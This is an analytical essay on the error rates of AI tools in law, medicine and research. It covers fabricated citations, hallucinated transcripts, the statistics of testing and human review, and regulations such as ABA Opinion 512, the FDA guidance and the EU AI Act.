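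*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and needed hospital treatment. The doctors learned of ChatGPT's role only because he told them, and they never saw the conversation, so they could not tell exactly what advice he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

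*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reported invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts that OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, made from short recordings. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool used a version of Whisper, deleted the original recordings for data safety reasons. A doctor who later doubted a sentence in the notes could not have checked it against the recording.

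Hospital reporting systems missed most harm to patients long before language models arrived. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general estimated that they captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff often did not think the event was something they should report. If a hospital encouraged reporting and the share rose to 28%, the number of reports would double although care was no worse. If a tool made its errors harder to recognise, reports could fall while harm increased.

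To count errors properly, researchers have to review a sample drawn from all records, including those that caused no complaint, as in the study of AI Consult in Nairobi.

### Fabricated references in published research

Published papers are easier to audit because anyone can check every reference in a conference's papers. *GhostCite* checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at leading conferences on AI and computer security. It found invalid or fabricated references in 604 papers (1.07%), with an 80.9% increase in 2025. The 1.07% is not a rate for language models alone, because the audit covers several years before ChatGPT and some authors made up or mangled references without it. The sharp rise in 2025 is better evidence of language models' influence.

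GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. In January 2026 it reported at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of the papers (1.05%). Several expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it. If the average paper had 40 references, about one reference in 1,900 was fabricated.

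Fabricated references may be more common in papers that have not been through peer review. A month earlier, GPTZero had found more than 50 in a scan of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, or about one for every six papers, compared with one for every 48 at NeurIPS. The comparison is rough because the 300 papers may not have been typical of all submissions.

False positives are a serious problem when so few references are fake. An automatic checker can flag a genuine reference because the work is unpublished, has changed its title or is missing from the database. Suppose a conference has 200,000 references and 100 are fabricated. A checker that catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or 20 for every fabricated reference. A person therefore has to inspect each flagged reference before accusing an author.

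Conference organisers and publishers have responded differently to incorrect references. NeurIPS told Fortune that they do not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. An experiment can be sound even if the paper cites an invented source, but the invented source shows that the authors did not read everything they cited. ICLR hired GPTZero to check later submissions. Springer Nature retracted a textbook, *Mastering Machine Learning*, in 2025. Retraction Watch, a website that follows withdrawn research, had checked 18 of the book's 46 references and found that two thirds of those did not exist or contained substantial errors.

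### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share containing false material × share of those that reach the record

The table combines the 376 cases in Charlotin's database from the third quarter of 2026 with two invented totals for the number of documents that people filed with AI help. Only the number on the left comes from the database. For simplicity, the table treats each case as one document.

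| Invented total of documents | Recorded cases as a share of documents | True share if one bad document in ten reaches the record |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.94% (1 in 106) | 9.4% |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0094% (1 in 10,600) | 0.094% |

The same 376 cases could therefore mean that one document in 11 contains false material, or one in about 1,060. A change in use can also hide a change in reliability. Recorded cases fell by 14% between the second and third quarters, from 435 to 376, but if the number of AI-assisted documents had doubled over the same period, the rate of recorded cases per document would have fallen by 57%.

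A study of 1,600 filings by people representing themselves in US federal courts estimated that AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that software for detecting AI text is unreliable. If the estimate is roughly right, the number of cases of AI errors involving these litigants could have grown several times over without any model becoming less accurate.

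The third factor, the share of errors that are recorded, is probably higher for fabricated citations than for unsupported ones, which are harder to catch. Hicks also describes AI arguments that hurt the client unnoticed, as the unedited page in the Delaware patent brief could have done if its author had not caught it. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, Charlotin's count will fall faster than the number of errors.

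## What testing, checking and approval should come before use

An organisation needs about 300 trials without an error before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that a tool is wrong less than 1% of the time. Rules in law, medicine and research rarely require a test of this size. Most let professionals use an untested tool and hold them responsible for its mistakes, so catching those mistakes depends largely on how well they check its output.

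### How many trials a claim needs

If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* answers in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row is just under 5%, so 299 trials without an error rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed at this confidence level. If the tool makes a mistake during the test, it needs more trials to support the same claim.

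| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

Good tools can fail such a test. One that is wrong 0.5% of the time would get through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time.

The estimated limit on fabrication also depends on whether references or prompts are counted. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabrications among 4,979 references from OpenEvidence. If every reference were an independent trial, the fabrication rate would be below about 0.06%. But the references came from only 150 prompts, and fabrications could cluster in the answers to a few of them. When prompts are counted instead, the result is still consistent with up to 2% of answers containing a fabricated reference.

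A law firm that wanted less than a 1% chance of a bad citation in a 30-citation brief would need an error rate of about one in 3,000. To show that, it would have to check about 9,000 citations, or 300 briefs, and find no errors. Few firms could check that many by hand, so most can't rely on testing alone.

The trials also have to resemble the work the tool will do. On Vals AI's legal research benchmark, models did far better on health law than on family law, so a firm that tested a tool mainly on health law would learn little about how well it would handle divorce cases. Even if 30 of 300 test questions concerned family law and the tool answered all 30 correctly, its error rate in family law could still be almost 10%.

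Test results may no longer hold after an update. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 gave more false citations than an older GPT-4o version, so a newer model is not always safer for a given task. An organisation should keep its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data, and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the document collection changes. It may need a contract requiring the seller to announce such changes, since some companies do not disclose which model they use.

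### What a reviewer adds

If a share *r* of citations is bad and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the remaining share of bad citations is *r*(1 − *c*). If 1% of citations are bad and the reviewer catches 90% of them, 0.1% are still bad. The chance of at least one bad citation in a 30-citation brief falls from 26% to about 3% (1 − 0.999^30). A model that made a tenth as many errors would achieve the same without a reviewer.

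This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. In practice, the reviewer may not know the fact that the model got wrong. A solicitor who has not heard that fixed-term tenancies ended would approve a model's outdated advice to the English tenant, and the review would increase confidence in the advice without making it more accurate.

The table shows what happens if nobody can see 30% of the errors and each reviewer catches 90% of the rest.

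| Review | Share of errors caught | Chance of an error in a 30-citation brief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| One reviewer, no blind spot | 90% | 3% |
| Two independent reviewers, no blind spot | 99% | 0.3% |
| One reviewer, shared blind spot | 63% | 11% |
| Two reviewers, shared blind spot | 69% | 9% |

When reviewers share the blind spot, a second reviewer hardly helps, and adding more would never bring the chance below 8.6%. The solicitor would do better to check the current official text than to ask a colleague with the same out-of-date knowledge. A second language model may have the same weakness if it was trained on similar material.

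Even without a blind spot, a 90% catch rate may be optimistic. Law students using Worledge and colleagues' court assistant, with a checklist and ten minutes per case, caught about 84% of the defects. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in practice documents. If they catch 45 out of 50, their true rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

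Checking uses up some of the time the tool saves. In Schwarcz and colleagues' first results, law students finished five of the tasks 12% to 37% faster with AI. On a brief that normally takes ten hours, that would save between 72 and 222 minutes. If a lawyer needs five minutes to confirm that a case supports the claim it is cited for, 30 citations take 150 minutes. Overall, the lawyer would save 72 minutes at the top of the range and lose 78 minutes at the bottom. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit, because a careful lawyer would read the cases anyway and only the extra checking should count. But a firm that reports the time saved on drafting without the time spent on review overstates it.

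### A sequence of controls

Suppose a housing charity wants to use a language model to help its advisers. The controls below are in the order the charity would need them. The evidence for some is good, but no trial has tested the whole sequence.

The charity should first define which tasks the model may do. It might let the model summarise a tenant's letters and draft replies, let it state a notice period only with the official text attached, and forbid it from predicting how a judge will rule. The evidence for this is indirect. The same tool can help with one task and not another, and neither of Schwarcz's tools improved students' work on a contract. A written policy does little by itself. In the Mississippi case described earlier, the firm required lawyers to verify the software's output, but its lawyer did not.

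The charity should next test the tool locally on past enquiries whose correct answers it has established. No study compares organisations that test locally with those that don't, but the differences between subjects and between model versions are a strong reason to do it. The charity should record harmful omissions as well as false statements. It should test the tool both on its own and with advisers using it, since a model's own score does not predict how well its users will do.

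The tool should then link each claim to the passage that supports it. The highlighting experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe is good evidence that this saves readers time. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

The charity should allow the model to leave questions unanswered, and should decide who will answer them instead. Demir's results suggest that passing a question to a person whenever two different kinds of model give conflicting answers can halve the number of wrong citations. This delays the answers to those questions, which can be dangerous. For example, a tenant with a court hearing the next day needs a person to take over at once.

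A qualified reviewer should approve anything that a client will act on. The reviewer needs enough knowledge to spot errors, access to the sources, time to read them, and the authority to reject the draft. The mammography study shows that expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice. It is less clear whether the reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the model's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who did so scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's opinion first. That model was usually right, so the result may not hold for a weaker one.

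The charity should log errors and how often advisers use the tool, so that it can calculate an error rate. Each error entry needs the model version, prompt, sources, answer and correction. Voluntary reports will probably miss most problems, as they do in US hospitals, so someone should also review a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

Finally, the charity should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. If it accepts an error rate of 1% and audits 100 answers a month, it might suspend the tool after four errors in a month. At a true error rate of 1%, it would suspend the tool by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate had risen to 5%, it would do so in 74% of months. A single error that could lead to a tenant losing her home should also be enough to suspend the tool. No trial shows how much harm such stopping rules prevent, but without a rule, staff would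 have to argue about whether a problem is serious while they keep using the tool.

### Rules for lawyers and courts

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. A lawyer must understand the tool's limits, protect clients' confidences, and check the output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. Managers must set clear policies and supervise their staff. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the time actually spent, even when a tool makes the work faster.

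The opinion accepts testing as a partial substitute for review. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a few contracts and found them accurate does not have to read every contract in a large set. The opinion does not specify how many contracts to check. If the lawyer checked 30 and found no errors, the tool could still be wrong about nearly one in ten of the others. The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, but the Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw is a reason for caution about that.

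In England, the main authority is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before they advise a client or address a court. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure compliance, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. A public reprimand alone will rarely be a sufficient penalty.

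A barrister's document for a man seeking housing from his local council cited *El Gendi*, a case that does not exist. Its reference number belonged to a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so checking only that the number was genuine would not have revealed the error. The document also stated that the law requires a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a decision, when the statute says only that it "may". Finding both errors required reading the judgment and the statute.

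American courts disagree about whether lawyers should disclose that they used AI. The Superior Court in Cherokee County, Georgia, requires lawyers to disclose it in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). New York's courts do not require disclosure, but lawyers must verify every citation and document it, as The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) explains. New York's approach is closer to what the evidence supports, because a disclosure may lead a judge to look harder at a filing but does not show that anyone has read the cases.

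From the start of 2027, anyone who files a document prepared with AI in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit must certify that a person has verified all the authorities and quotations, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). If they break the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike out the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine. The September draft also covered the legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), but Henderson mentions only authorities and quotations. A certificate limited to those would not cover some of the unsupported claims that are hardest to catch.

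According to InternetUA, the Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that lawyers must already check their filings, but said the court kept seeing unchecked AI material. No study has yet measured whether requiring a certificate reduces the amount of unchecked material.

State courts are moving in the same direction. Connecticut requires lawyers and people representing themselves to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, and they can lose their case if they don't (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). Florida's Supreme Court has issued a rule on false AI-generated material (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is trying to keep such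 material out of that state's filings (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*).

England may set stricter rules for AI use in evidence than in written arguments. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The council's interim proposal required no declaration for written arguments as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The distinction makes sense because a judge can't look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a case. These are recommendations, and the council has called for a new practice direction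 to put rules in place, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court set out rules for the courts' use of AI. AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them, and judges remain responsible for their judgments. Parties can choose whether to use a court's AI services and can stop at any time. These rules do not cover private legal assistants such as ChatLaw. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to take steps to improve its accuracy, but set no maximum error rate for legal advice.

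### Rules for medical software

In the United States, the main question is whether a tool counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, software does not count as one if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must also support a health professional, not a patient, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely mainly on the software's advice.

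Under these conditions, the FDA can treat two almost identical tools differently. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device, because the doctor has too little time to examine the reasoning. Software that warns of sepsis is a device for the same reason.

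The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option, but it now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's deregulation policy. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, although the reissued guidance still refers readers to the international version of that document.

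Tools based on language models can qualify for the exemption. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official says that such a tool may meet the fourth condition if a professional can adequately review the basis for its advice. The agency recommends that makers describe their data, methods and test results in plain language. But it doesn't specifically recommend how to test whether doctors can review the advice, and it sets no accuracy threshold for exempt software.

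This is a weak point because a doctor who can review a recommendation may still not do so properly. Cooley rightly criticises the FDA for citing only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias, but newer evidence supports that concern. Both Jabbour's and Qazi's teams found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate, even on written cases with no patient waiting. If anything, the FDA may be too confident that doctors will catch errors when they have time.

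Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Whether a product is a device also depends on its intended use, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can avoid device rules even if many people ask it about chest pain. These users have the least protection and are among those least able to judge the advice.

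The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind most chatbots, recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve models intended for health care. It also recommends independent audits after release when organisations use a model on a large scale. Governments are not legally required to follow the guidance.

### The EU AI Act

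The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and AI that helps a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk.

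None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used by courts, will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the duties of both providers and users. Medical devices still have to meet the EU's existing device law in the meantime.

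The delay is partly because the technical standards are not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Without the remaining standards, a company has no agreed way to show that its system is accurate enough.

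The Act also leaves a large gap in its coverage of legal tools. It treats a research tool as high-risk when a judge uses it, but generally not when a law firm does. Even for a court's system, the provider can usually carry out the required assessment without an outside inspector.

### Journals and conferences

Research has no regulator that approves writing or search tools, so journals and conferences rely on authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI as an author. Authors must disclose how they used it, review its output and take responsibility for the whole paper, including the references. Reviewers must not put a confidential manuscript into a tool that may not keep it private.

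ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference similarly required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and made them responsible for the results. The organisers could reject a paper without further review if its authors broke the rules. Policies like these make clear who is to blame, but they do not ensure that anyone opens the references. The 51 NeurIPS papers with fabricated references had all passed peer review. Checking references automatically on submission, then having a person check each one flagged, would catch most fabrications with little effort. It would still miss citations of real papers that do not support the claim.

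| Rule | Who answers for an error | What someone must show before use | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | The lawyer and the firm's managers | Nothing about the tool's error rate | People without a lawyer |
| High Court | The lawyer; leaders must ensure compliance | That the research matches authoritative sources | People without a lawyer |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Whoever files the document | A certificate of human checking | Advice that never reaches the court |
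| Chinese court rules | The judge | No set level of accuracy | Private legal assistants |
| FDA guidance | The maker of a device; mainly the clinician if the software is exempt | Evidence that depends on the type of device; none to the FDA if exempt | Chatbots not intended for medical use |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | The provider and the organisation using the system | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Most tools used by law firms |
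| Medical journal editors | The authors | How they used AI | Whether each source supports its claim |

### Approval before sale, or liability afterwards

Whether a regulator should approve expert tools before sale depends largely on how easily people can find and correct errors later. The case for approval is strongest where they can't do this. A patient may never learn that a missed diagnosis came from a model, and compensation does not undo an injury. Approval also makes the company that knows the product best pay for testing. One test with thousands of cases is cheaper than hundreds of small hospital tests, each of which could rule out only very high error rates.

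Opponents argue that approval is slow and can protect established companies, since small ones may not be able to afford it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the recent changes mostly cosmetic. Another objection is that an approval applies to the version tested, but developers release new models every few months. The FDA can partly address this for medical devices by authorising planned updates in advance, along with the tests the maker must run on each one.

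Liability is more flexible because it applies to any tool and any version. But it works only if the injured person notices the error, can trace it to the tool and can afford to sue. It also tends to fall on the professional, who cannot inspect the model. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised directive that treats software as a product. Under the directive, a software maker can owe compensation for an injury caused by a defect, even if the maker was not careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a client who loses a lawsuit because of a false citation.

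Professional liability and prior approval suit different uses. Liability works reasonably well in court, where an opponent has a reason to find a false citation and a judge can usually correct it. The case for approval is much stronger for software that warns of sepsis or advises patients directly, because no opponent has a reason to look for its errors. Legal advice outside court is harder to classify. Nobody checks it, and a tenant who gives notice because of a wrong answer may not be able to withdraw it.

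### Strict review, or wider access

Strict review requires a qualified person, and many people cannot afford one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help or too little help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Without unreviewed answers, they would often have no answer at all. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) aims to improve access to justice and reduce costs while maintaining confidence in the rule of law.

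Wider access also burdens others, because opponents have to pay lawyers to answer invented arguments and judges have to read them. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that English judges are struggling with claims that people without lawyers have drafted with AI. Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice, has suggested a strict page limit. That would reduce the court's workload without banning the tools, although a short claim can still rely on a false statement of law.

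The dispute depends on how an unreviewed tool affects the decisions of people who would otherwise have no help. In an invented example, 1,000 tenants need advice and a charity's staff can review answers for only 200 of them. Tenants decide correctly 99% of the time with reviewed answers and 50% of the time without help. If the charity offers only reviewed answers, 598 tenants decide correctly. If it also gives the other 800 an unreviewed tool that raises their accuracy to 80%, the total rises to 838. If they do no better with the tool than without it, as Bean and colleagues found in medicine, the total stays at 598. If the tool misleads them and their accuracy falls to 40%, the total drops to 518.

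Only a trial with the people who would use the tool can show which of these outcomes is most likely; a benchmark score cannot. No such trial has yet compared getting unreviewed legal advice from a current model with getting no advice. The totals also count all mistakes equally, although losing a home is far worse than sending an unnecessary letter.

Until better evidence exists, a charity can match the amount of review to the harm an error could do. The tenant with multiple sclerosis could safely use an unreviewed tool to find the notice period, as long as it links to the official information sheet and she reads it. Giving notice before she knows whether Universal Credit will cover the extra bedroom is much harder to undo, so an adviser with half an hour to spare should use it to review her case before she sends the notice.
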